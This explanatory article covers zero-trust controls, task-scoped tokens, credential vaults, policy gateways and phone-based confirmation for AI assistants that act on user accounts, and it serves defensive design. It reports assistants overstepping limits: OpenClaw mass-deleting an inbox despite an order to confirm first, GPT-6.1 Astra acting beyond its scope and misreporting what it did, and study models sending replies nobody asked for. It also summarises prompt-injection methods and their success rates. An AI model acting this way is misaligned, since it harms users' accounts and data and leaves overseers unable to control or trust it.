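# Zero-trust controls and separate-channel confirmation for AI assistants that act on user accounts

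## What an assistant can do with your accounts, and why a login check is not enough

An AI assistant that acts on a person's accounts is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that let it send an email, open a file or make a payment in the user's name. Such an assistant can have valid permission to use an account and still do something with it that the user never wanted. Two safeguards address this problem. Zero-trust controls check every action the assistant proposes, however recently the user logged in. Separate-channel confirmation asks the user to approve the riskiest actions on their phone or another device before they happen.

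Suppose the owner of a small design studio gives an assistant access to her mailbox, her cloud files and a payment method. She asks it to pay a €480 invoice from a printing supplier and to send her accountant only the summary totals. The assistant has to find the invoice among her emails, read the supplier's bank details, make the payment, open the studio's accounts and write to the accountant. In doing so, it handles a lot of material that neither the supplier nor the accountant should see.

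### What the assistant holds

The owner could give the assistant her passwords. A password gives access to everything in an account, including the page for changing the password, and the service cannot tell whether she or the assistant is using it. To revoke that access, she would have to change the password and sign in again on her own devices.

An assistant that works inside a user's browser does not need her password. After she logs in, her mail service stores a session token in the browser, a string that the browser sends with each later request so that she does not have to log in again. Anything that controls the browser can do whatever the session allows.

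Delegated access is narrower because she lets the assistant act for her on an account without giving it the means to log in. The assistant's operator sends her to the mail service's own login page, where she signs in and the service lists the permissions the assistant is requesting. If she agrees, the service issues an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder perform a stated set of operations until it expires or she revokes it. The assistant's software attaches the token to each request, and the service checks that the token is genuine, is current and covers the requested operation. OAuth is the common standard for this exchange.

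The token's scope is the stated set of operations and resources. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) arranges a personal assistant's permissions as a tree, which shows how finely a designer could divide them. Reading the inbox, searching email, drafting a reply and sending email are separate entries, as are reading, uploading and sharing cloud files, and card access. The studio owner's errand needs four or five of these. It does not need permission to delete files, so a careful setup would leave that out.

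Even a careful setup has a gap, because a scope usually specifies only a kind of operation and a kind of resource. Permission to send email lets an assistant send three totals to the accountant, but also the studio's whole ledger to a stranger. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) describes a customer-support assistant that is meant to issue small goodwill refunds but holds a broad scope for changing billing records because no narrower one exists. When a user asks for a $10,000 refund, the assistant pays it, and the access layer doesn't block it. Auth0 sells authorisation software and has an interest in the example, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading what a typical scope permits. The article also warns against copying all of a user's permissions to an assistant, because the user exercises them selectively while the assistant holds them for every later task.

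### How a permitted assistant does harm

Sometimes the assistant misunderstands the request. The studio's totals are on the first sheet of a workbook whose other sheets list every client and every unpaid bill, and the assistant attaches the whole workbook. This can happen without an attack and with every permission in order. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, point out that people delegate in casual, ambiguous language, and that an assistant with no history of a user's habits tends to interpret requests generously. They also tested messages that mixed several flows of information, each of which needed its own authorisation. In the worst case, permission for one flow was wrongly applied to another 65% of the time. The email to the accountant has the same risk because the permitted totals and the private ledger are in one file.

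Overreach is an action beyond what the user asked for, whether or not an attacker caused it. After paying the €480, the assistant might set up a monthly payment to the same supplier, or read six months of bank statements to see whether the studio can afford one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates action overreach from data overreach. Its participants supervised an assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's goals. These included phoning an airport when the task didn't require a call (action overreach) and reading bank activity to help with a trip budget (data overreach). The researchers scripted all 18 actions, so the study doesn't show how often real assistants overreach. The distinction is still useful because excess reading leaves no payment or sent message for the user to notice.

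Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured a rate for something close to overreach. They asked an email assistant only to summarise pending legal correspondence, in which some senders had mentioned that an automatic acknowledgement would be fine. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, sent replies anyway in 49.8% of cases. A version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection did so in 85.1%. Both models are old now, but the difference suggests that training against one failure can make another worse.

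In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed the problem. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. According to a Reuters report, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had trouble with "scope authorization": it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. In the Wall Street Journal account carried by Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping going when the model meets friction and staying within its scope. Developers want both,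 but GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on the first and regressed on the second. If Jain is right, some overreach comes from the same persistence that makes an assistant useful.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, reports that this model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made these comparisons itself. Less than four weeks after publishing them, the company judged the next version unfit for release, so a user who grants permissions to one model cannot assume that its replacement will be equally restrained.

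In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a page, email or file that an assistant reads as an instruction and follows against the user's wishes. Someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox could alter the invoice to say that the bank details have changed and that the studio has already cleared the new account for payment. Such text need not look like an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote business emails claiming that company rules already authorised the recipient's assistant to reply, and paired each with a near-identical email that made no such claim. Two filters that Meta built to catch injections could hardly tell the two kinds of email apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

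### How far developers have got against injection

Developers have made real progress against prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public contest that they ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rules favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, and those models date from 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that the organisers have rerun the contest through August 2026, with scenarios that include leaks of private data and unintended financial transactions.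 Fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the contest now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

That last figure comes from Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report that also shows why the figure is not conclusive. The researchers built 100 scenarios in which the planted text asks for a tool call unrelated to the user's task. They then had a group of cooperating AI agents search for wording that worked, with up to 320 tries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted every attempt in 87% of scenarios through the first 150 tries and in 66% through all of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10%, and each of three leading open-weight models in 1%.

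A user would probably face better odds than these. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google places around the model, and most of the target actions were harmless, which gave the models less reason to refuse than a suspicious bank transfer would. In a separate test with the surrounding defences on, a variant of the attack succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The attacker's strength also mattered. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario for 150 tries when weaker Gemini models did the attacking, and its resistance fell to 87% of scenarios only when Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker. A good score against this year's attackers is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will resist next year's.

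*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that work through a computer's command line and found that attack success rates varied widely across 19 models. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, but many of the models are small or old, so the average is a poor guide to current products. Even against the best model, attacks succeeded in 3.2% of runs.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that better training can close the gap completely. They argue informally that an attacker can always supply a false statement that would make the action proper if it were true, such as that the supplier has changed banks or that the accountant has approved the transfer. Such statements are sometimes true, so an assistant that rejects them all will leave genuine invoices unpaid, while one that accepts them all will eventually pay a thief. No fixed rule can stop every attack of this sort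 without also blocking some legitimate requests. This argument applies only to an assistant that must decide on the evidence it already has, and the studio owner can get more evidence by phoning the supplier.

### Why the login does not help

Multi-factor login asks for something beyond a password, such as a code or a tap on a phone. It works well against a thief who has only the password. In the studio's case, the owner signs in on Monday with her password and a code, and grants the assistant access. The altered invoice arrives on Tuesday. On Wednesday she asks the assistant to pay it, and the assistant uses a valid token to send €480 to the wrong account. Multi-factor login did not prevent this because the owner had completed it herself, on the right device, two days before the harmful request.

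Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call this the hijacked authorized agent. They write about supercomputing centres, which use different credentials, but their reasoning also applies to user accounts. Authentication checks who is asking and stops a program without credentials, while authorisation checks what a program may do and stops one that exceeds its permissions. A hijacked assistant passes both checks because it already holds every permission it needs. "The defender's toolkit checks identity, but not intent," they write. An assistant that misunderstands or overreaches within its scope also passes both checks.

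Stricter handling of tokens helps only partly. Auth0 recommends tokens that cover a single task and expire within minutes, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen token and leaves the assistant no authority to act between tasks. But the bad payment happens during the task, while the token is still valid. Making the owner log in again just before the payment would prove that she was present, but not that she had seen where the money was going.

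She also can't count on noticing afterwards. In one contest scenario that Dziemian and colleagues describe, text in a marketing email led the assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary, which looked ordinary.

### Checking the action as well as the login

Zero trust is the security principle that no request should be trusted because of where it comes from or an earlier login; the system checks each one against identity, context and policy. It arose in response to networks that trusted any machine already inside them, and the American standards body NIST later set it out as a formal architecture. Li and colleagues caution that existing zero-trust systems mostly check who is making a request and in what circumstances, and a hijacked assistant can pass both checks. With assistants, the system must also check the action itself,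 including whether the studio has paid this account before, whether the sum is within a limit, and whether the attachment holds more than totals. A gateway, which is software outside the assistant's control, does the checking because a misled assistant would approve its own mistake.

A policy cannot settle some questions, such as whether the printer has really changed banks. Step-up confirmation handles such cases by requiring the user's extra approval, but only for actions that the policy marks as high-risk. The system sends the request through a separate channel, where the assistant can neither read nor answer it. Email is unsuitable because an assistant with permission to read the user's inbox could read a code sent there. In the arrangement Auth0 describes, the user receives a notification on a phone she has enrolled in advance, and the system issues a token for that one action only if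 she approves. If she refuses or does not respond, the action does not go ahead. Requests must be rare for this method to work, because people who receive too many stop reading them.

With both safeguards in place, the €480 payment would go through seven steps:

1. Proposal: the assistant submits a request to pay €480 to a particular account for a particular invoice. It does not yet hold a credential that can move the money.
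2. Policy: the gateway compares the request with its rules. A familiar payee might go straight through, but this account number is new, so the rules call for confirmation.
3. Channel: the gateway contacts the owner's phone by a route outside the assistant's reach.
4. Identity check: the phone asks for a fingerprint, a face or a PIN, as evidence that the person holding it is the owner.
5. Display: the screen shows the payee, the account number and the amount. The gateway builds this screen from the payment request itself and ignores the assistant's description of it.
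6. Decision: the owner approves or refuses, perhaps after a call to the supplier.
7. Execution: the gateway releases the payment if it is exactly the one she approved. A change to the amount or the account number voids the approval.

The email to the accountant can follow the same route, but it is harder to display. A workbook with the client list on its fourth sheet doesn't fit on a phone screen the way an amount and an account number do.

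## Zero-trust controls on an assistant's credentials and actions

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) predates AI assistants with access to people's accounts. It addresses organisations whose staff work from home networks and personal laptops and whose data sits on rented cloud servers. It compares a network that trusts anyone already inside to an airport where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint close to each thing it protects. The studio owner's assistant has a broad token from Monday's login, so, like a passenger in the boarding area, it is already trusted when it reads the altered invoice on Wednesday.

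A zero-trust design separates deciding on a request from enforcing the decision. A policy engine decides whether to allow the request, using the organisation's rules and what it can learn about the requester. A policy administrator carries out the decision by issuing any credential the session needs and instructing the policy enforcement point, which sits between the requester and the resource and opens or closes the connection. These components exchange instructions on a separate path from the data. When the requester is an assistant, it acts only in that role, and a gateway both applies the rules and forwards or withholds each tool call.

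### How the tenets carry over

Rose and colleagues list seven tenets. Two of them apply to an assistant without change: treat every data source and service as something to protect, and secure all communication whatever network it comes from. The other five need translating:

- The system grants access for one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs. An assistant can read an invoice, pay it and write to an accountant within one session, so it needs a check on each action.
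- A dynamic policy determines access, and may consider the requester's past behaviour, the time and the sensitivity of the resource. For an assistant, the policy must also consider what the user asked for, which may exist only as a casual sentence in a chat.
- The organisation monitors the integrity of its devices and software. A hijacked assistant passes this check because its software is unaltered and up to date. Only the text it has read is different.
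- Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the system may repeat them during use. Repeating the authentication shows that the same assistant is still making the requests, which is true whether or not someone has hijacked it.
- The organisation collects information about activity and uses it to improve its policies. This works for assistants too, as long as the information comes from the systems around the assistant and not from the assistant's own account of its work.

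Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* that a system should treat every model output as potentially malicious and verify each tool call before it runs. Li and colleagues built a version of this for supercomputers. They give each assistant a profile of the files, network addresses and tools that its task requires, and a monitor compares its behaviour with the profile. This comparison cannot distinguish an attack that stays within the profile from ordinary work. The profile alone caught 75% of the attacks in their tests, and adding the signatures of known attacks raised the figure to 100%. Because they wrote the attacks themselves, the 100% figure is weak evidence of how well the system would catch new ones.

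Rose and colleagues wrote for employers. They say that the tenets do not cover consumer-facing processes because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on its customers, though it may be able to apply some of them to registered customers. The studio owner has no security department to apply the tenets for her. Her mail service, her bank and the assistant's operator each control one part of the route, and each can apply the controls described below only to that part.

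### Why an instruction is not a boundary

The easiest control is to tell the assistant what it may not do. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to manage her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked on a test inbox for weeks and she had come to trust it. She then started using it on her real inbox.

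She described the incident in a post on X on 23 February, which Willison (2026) reproduces. She had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", but it began quickly deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Her screenshots show it issuing commands to search and delete mail while she asked what it was doing. A comment in one command describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails and quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake".

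Nobody attacked Yue's assistant. Her instruction was text in the model's input, alongside all the other text it was processing. The credential allowed the assistant to delete mail, and no software between the model and the credential held deletions until she approved them. The assistant had worked well on the test inbox for weeks, but that had not changed what the credential allowed.

Silverlock states the general rule in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network-security company Cloudflare: "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Prompt instructions can still shape what an assistant tries to do, but enforcement has to happen where its tool calls and network connections pass. A gateway that required approval for bulk deletion would have stopped OpenClaw from deleting Yue's emails without approval, whatever the model produced, provided OpenClaw had no other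 way into the mailbox. That condition is hard to meet for an assistant that runs commands on its owner's computer. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* recommends confining such assistants to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine where they can run programs but reach little else.

### An identity for the assistant, and a token with two names

The first control is to give the assistant its own identity. NIST objects to shared passwords because they leave nobody accountable for a transaction. It wants each assistant to have a separate identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it. For software inside a company, a framework such as SPIFFE can issue cryptographic identities to running programs.

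The studio owner's bank can then apply stricter rules to the assistant than to her, such as by not letting it change her contact details. The bank can do this only if the assistant identifies itself, because an assistant working through her logged-in browser looks much like her to the bank. NIST acknowledges that services have little control over the assistants consumers bring, and that work on credentials binding an assistant to its user is at an early stage.

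The next control identifies both the owner and the assistant in the access token. Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, lets software trade one token for another with a narrower scope. The new token can list the owner as the person whose authority it carries and the assistant as the current actor. If the assistant passes part of the job to a second assistant, the token can record both assistants. In Silverlock's design, the system then allows only what the owner's rights, the assistant's rights and the approved task all permit, so an assistant working for a junior employee cannot use the privileges it has when it works for the finance director.

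An ordinary token works for anyone who holds a copy. The DPoP standard ties the token to a secret key that the assistant's software keeps, and each request must include proof that the software holds the key. A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without the key. The proof covers the type of request and the web address but not the contents, so it does not protect the amount or account number in a payment request. An attacker who hijacks the assistant does not need to steal a token, because the assistant's own software will attach a valid proof to the harmful request.

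### The same errand with two tokens

A token with a narrow scope and a short life limits the harm that a hijacked assistant can do. Suppose the thief's text in the invoice hijacks the studio owner's assistant. If she connected the assistant months ago with a broad token, it can access her whole mailbox and all her cloud files, and make payments from the business account. If the system instead issued a token for this errand only, the assistant has fifteen minutes in which it can read the supplier's messages, open the accounts workbook, send one email to the accountant and make one payment of up to €480.

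| | With the broad, long-lived token | With the task-scoped token |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Pay any account, up to the bank's own limits, as often as the bank allows | Pay up to €480 once, possibly to the thief |
| Email | Read everything, including password-reset links; write to anyone; delete warnings from the bank | Read the supplier's messages; send the accountant false totals or a harmful link |
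| Files | Copy, share or delete any file | Send the accountant the whole workbook |
| Afterwards | Do any of this again next month | Nothing, once the fifteen minutes are over |
| If a thief copies the token | Use all these powers from another computer until someone revokes it | Use what is left of them for a few minutes, or not at all if the token needs a key |

The second column is much shorter, but it still includes the loss described earlier, in which €480 goes to the wrong account because the owner did ask for a payment of that size. Fixing the payee in the token would prevent this if the system took the account number from an earlier payment and not from the invoice. If the studio hasn't paid the supplier before, the invoice may be the only source.

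Most services do not offer scopes this fine. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension that NIST names, let software specify the details of the permissions it requests, but the service has to support them. If it does not, the gateway has to hold the broad token itself and refuse any email not addressed to the accountant. A flaw in the gateway would then expose all of the token's permissions.

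Somebody must also decide what each task requires. Silverlock has a person define a template for each recurring task, such as a nightly check of two ledgers, and does not let the assistant widen it while working. This suits a company that repeats the same jobs better than a person whose requests keep changing. NIST's cybersecurity centre treats the problem as unsolved. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an assistant when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take.

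### Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

When a user pastes a password or an access key into a chat, the text can end up in the conversation history, logs, error messages and the assistant's long-term memory, and planted instructions can later cause the model to reveal it. A credential vault avoids this by keeping the secret in separate software. The assistant names the connection it wants to use, such as the studio's mailbox, and sends a request without the credential. The vault adds the credential before forwarding the request, but only if the request is going to the address registered for that connection.

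Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested one such vault on 27 September 2026. The vault, Corvic Security Vault, is a product of their employer, Corvic AI. They ran code in the environment where the company's assistants run code, gave it access to one connection at a time, and looked for the secret where a thief would, including the program's settings and twelve common file locations. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, which would have exposed a credential the vault had attached by mistake.

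The researchers wrote down the secure outcome for each of 16 checks beforehand, and all 16 came out as expected. A request to the code-hosting site GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it held no credential. Without this control, the clean results might have meant only that the code had no network access. A second connection, to a service for economic data, failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request and the service rejected it. The researchers scored whether connections worked separately from leaks, so this failure is not among the 16 results.

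The result supports only the claim that this vault did not leak its secrets to these probes on that day. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen checks by the vendor are a small test. The checks did not include redirects, where a website passes a request on to a different address, although these are an obvious test for a vault that relies on addresses. They also did not include connections that run through a browser.

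They also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact to give a score of up to 25. The vault lowers the score for secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but lowers prompt injection only from 25 to 12 and connections with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. The scores are opinions, but the ordering makes sense because the hijacked assistant in the studio never needs to see the bank credential. It requests a payment, and the vault supplies the credential as it would for any other payment.

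### Checking each call at the gateway

The gateway is the first of these controls to examine the action itself. In Silverlock's design, the gateway makes up for the gap in DPoP by freezing a complete copy of the request, including the recipient and any other detail that affects what the request can do. It checks that copy and sends exactly the same one, so later changes to the request can't affect what is sent.

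Some actions look harmless individually but can cause harm together. The errand involves opening the ledger and sending an email, and that combination can deliver the ledger to a stranger. Silverlock proposes a "Trust Ratchet", a rule that removes permissions for the rest of the task when the assistant accesses sensitive material. When the studio's assistant asks to open the ledger, the gateway would remove its ability to contact anyone but the accountant before releasing the file. A second set of rules on the network connection would catch traffic that avoids the gateway. Cloudflare sells network-security services, and Silverlock reports no measurements of the design.

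*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a gateway in which a language model fills in a fixed form about each proposed tool call, with questions such as whether a value came from the user or from an untrusted document. Ordinary code, not the model, then decides by applying rules to the completed form. One group of rules limits the assistant to the tools and resources that the user's original request needs. Another prohibits certain actions in every task, such as sending data out because of text that an outsider planted. A third sets conditions, such as the user's approval, when the origin or target of an action is uncertain.

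Writing such rules by hand for hundreds of tools would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft them from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and examples of attacks. A program called a solver searched for any combination of answers on the form that would satisfy the rules and still violate a stated safety requirement. People reviewed the results over ten rounds, and the rules then stayed fixed. The solver's guarantee covers only the rules' logic. If the model wrongly records the thief's account number on the form as the owner's own choice, the rules will reach the wrong decision even though their logic is sound.

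The team tested the gateway on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two collections of simulated office, banking and similar tasks. AgentDojo is older and more predictable. AgentDyn includes tasks that legitimately require the assistant to follow some directions it finds while working, such as payment details in an invoice. The results below are for DeepSeek-v4-pro, the most capable of the four models tested when no gateway was present. The completed-task columns come from runs without an attack.

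| Gateway | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| DRIFT | 79.6% | 6.3% | 30.0% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACE | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also kept the assistant from finishing about one in seven of the AgentDojo tasks it would otherwise have completed, and more than one in five on AgentDyn. The loss depends on the model. With Qwen3.6-flash, ActGov did not reduce the number of AgentDyn tasks completed. CaMeL and ACE, two systems that constrain the assistant's plan more rigidly, blocked every AgentDyn attack but also prevented all useful work. The comparison may favor ActGov, since its developers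 ran the other systems themselves and had to adapt CaMeL to the test. Even so, the assistant completed more AgentDojo tasks with Progent than with ActGov, though a few attacks succeeded.

These attacks were also fairly weak. Fewer than one in ten succeeded without a gateway, and nobody adjusted them to get past ActGov's rules, as Google DeepMind's cooperating attackers adjusted theirs to each model. The team derived the rules from half of each collection's attack cases and tested them on the other half, so the test cases resembled those used to make the rules. When the team used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the assistant completed only 10.0% of the tasks. With the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. A personal assistant constantly meets unfamiliar requests, so this drop is probably the most serious obstacle to using such a gateway at home. A gateway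 can recover some of the lost work by prompting the user about doubtful actions, if it has sensible rules for when to do so.

### Logs and revocation

The last controls matter after something has gone wrong. Logs should come from the gateway, the vault and the network rather than the assistant, because an attacker who can influence an assistant's actions can also influence its description of them. Yue's case shows how little protection an assistant's own statements offer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that OpenClaw's replies included "I violated it" and a promise that it would not happen again, but the promise did not restrict what the software could do the next day.

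Silverlock recommends that each log entry record the task, the person behind it, the assistant, the action, the destination and the result of the policy check. The entry should also distinguish reading from changing, since an assistant that has read ten thousand records poses a different problem from one that has altered them. The studio owner could use such a log to find out which invoice led to the bad payment and whether a rule or a person allowed it. Because the log describes her clients and finances, it is sensitive and should contain only the details an investigation needs.

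Revocation ends the assistant's access without affecting the owner's. Yue could stop OpenClaw only by killing its processes on the computer where it ran. If the mailbox had accepted the assistant only through a token that she could cancel from her phone, she would not have needed to reach that computer. Revocation may not take effect immediately, because some services check a token's signature and expiry date but not whether the issuer has cancelled it. A cancelled token keeps working on those services until it expires, which is another reason to keep token lifetimes short. Neither logs nor revocation can undo a payment or unsend an email.

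### The state of official guidance

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstration systems from commercial products, asked for advice on applying existing identity standards to AI assistants. Its concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, consists mostly of questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an assistant, how an assistant can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its identity to that of the person who approves its actions. The NCCoE lists OAuth, SPIFFE and NIST's own zero-trust guidance among the possible solutions. The proposed project would begin with companies, where an employer controls both the assistant and the systems it uses. Individuals' own assistants might follow in a later round.

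The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the centre received around 650 responses by email, most of them with dozens of pages attached. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme and co-wrote the paper, told a conference that the centre had since decided to look at consumer uses as well. It will start with baseline requirements for identifying assistants, distinguishing them from people, and establishing that a user has delegated authority to one.

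The centre has also published a summary of the responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". The centre plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. For now, a developer who wants to protect a consumer's mailbox can draw on established standards but has no official guide to combining them.

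In its August post, NIST raises two concerns. People overshare their credentials with assistants because it is the quickest way to get an assistant working, and NIST expects this to continue until the secure way of connecting one is also easy. Some assistants can also ask the user for more information in the middle of a task, and NIST warns that they may ask for a password, which would defeat the purpose of keeping credentials in a vault.

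The other habit is asking the user too often. Attackers already exploit repeated requests by sending login notifications until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. An assistant that asks for access at every step trains users to approve by reflex even when there is no attacker, so their approvals no longer show that they agreed. Galluzzo repeated the warning at the conference and called the problem consent exhaustion.

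## Deciding which actions need the user's confirmation

To avoid consent exhaustion, a gateway's policy must require confirmation for only the few actions that warrant it. The most important factors are whether the user can undo the action, how much money it moves, whether the recipient is new, how sensitive the data is, and whether the action affects other people.

### What makes an action worth a question

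A mistake that the user can undo usually does little harm. The studio owner can retrieve a deleted email from the trash but can't take back one that has been sent. She can undo only the mistakes she notices, though, and some actions hide others, such as creating a mail rule that files the bank's warnings out of sight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes default rules that block Claude Code, the company's assistant for programmers, from switching off logs and changing its own permissions, as well as from destroying data.

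The amount is the easiest feature to check because the payment request contains it. Checking for a new recipient is harder because the gateway has to know where the account number or address came from. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes software that turns the user's request into a list of permitted operations and asks the user only if the request leaves a detail open. Of 100 simulated tasks, 29 needed a question. "Pay the printer's invoice" would need one because it doesn't include an account number.

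Sensitivity depends on where the data is going as well as what it contains, and the loss may fall on other people. The owner can risk her own €480, but the ledger names the studio's clients, who would be harmed by a leak and have not agreed to that risk. A policy should therefore require confirmation before the assistant shares the ledger, even if the owner would not mind the risk.

People will disagree about borderline cases however careful the criteria are. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether the user had authorised each of 106 proposed changes in simulated office tasks. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority either way.

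### Weighing the loss against the interruption

A simple calculation can combine these features. Let p be the chance that an action is unauthorised, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the user catches it when asked, and c the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With a question, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the user pays c every time. The question is worth asking when the saving is larger than the cost:

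**p × d × L > c**

The cost c includes the user's time and the harm from refusing a legitimate action by mistake. The example below uses invented numbers, with 20 seconds of her time worth €0.17 (about €30 an hour), and leaves out mistaken refusals for now.

| Payment (L) | p | d | p × d × L | c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 0.001 | 0.6 | €1.20 | €0.17 | Yes |
| €10 | 0.001 | 0.6 | €0.006 | €0.17 | No |

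With these values, asking for confirmation is worthwhile above about €283. If a new account number raises p to 0.01, the break-even amount drops to about €28. A policy should therefore require confirmation at much lower amounts for new recipients than for familiar ones.

The least certain number is p. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 44 documented cases of assistants exceeding their instructions into 286 simulated tasks. Four recent models did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the configuration. The rate should be much lower for ordinary errands, because the researchers built these tasks from known failures and left the forbidden action technically possible. But if p were 0.19 for some vague request, even the €10 payment would justify asking the user. Harmless-looking pressures led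 to more violations than planted instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%), so a policy of raising p only when an attack is suspected will miss many violations.

The cost c can also be lower than it looks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025) presents a model that places confirmations where they save the most time, given that finding an error later means redoing more steps. The study's 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster than when they confirmed only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. The study was about honest mistakes in long tasks, where a well-placed confirmation can save more time than it takes, even without counting the security benefit.

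### When an attacker picks the actions

The calculation treats p as an average over a class of actions. That is reasonable for accidents, which don't depend on where the policy sets its threshold. However, an attacker who learns that payments under €283 go through without a question will request €280. The average for small payments may still be one in a thousand, but for this payment p is close to 1. The gateway saves €0.17 by skipping a question that would have prevented an expected loss of €168.

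An attacker can also choose actions that the user is unlikely to catch. This lowers d, so the formula leads to fewer questions just when the user is easiest to fool. When d is low, asking the user is a poor safeguard, and the gateway should block the action or check it another way, for example by comparing the account number with earlier payments.

Repeated requests can push d down further. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. The attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the policy sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the malicious one to get through 40% of the time. When the policy sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. No people took part, and Turan chose how the reviewer's accuracy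 declined, so the simulation shows only how such an attack could work.

The attacker can also repeat a small action, so a limit on each payment needs a limit on the total. If the studio's gateway lets payments of up to €250 through without confirmation, a hijacked assistant could make twelve payments of €240 in an afternoon, and the studio would lose €2,880. With an added limit of €500 on unconfirmed payments in any seven days, the first two payments would go through, for €480, but the third would need confirmation because it would bring the total to €720.

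The limit covers any seven days because an allowance that reset every Monday would let the attacker take €480 late on Sunday and another €480 after midnight. A patient attacker could still take €480 a week, or almost €25,000 in a year, so the policy also needs a limit over a longer period. The gateway has to keep one count for the whole account, since otherwise a second assistant or a new session would start with a fresh allowance. Files and messages need similar limits, because sharing 300 client files one at a time exposes as much as sharing them together.

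### Who or what decides

A gateway can apply the criteria by asking the user every time, using fixed thresholds, following rules the user has written, or having a second model review each action.

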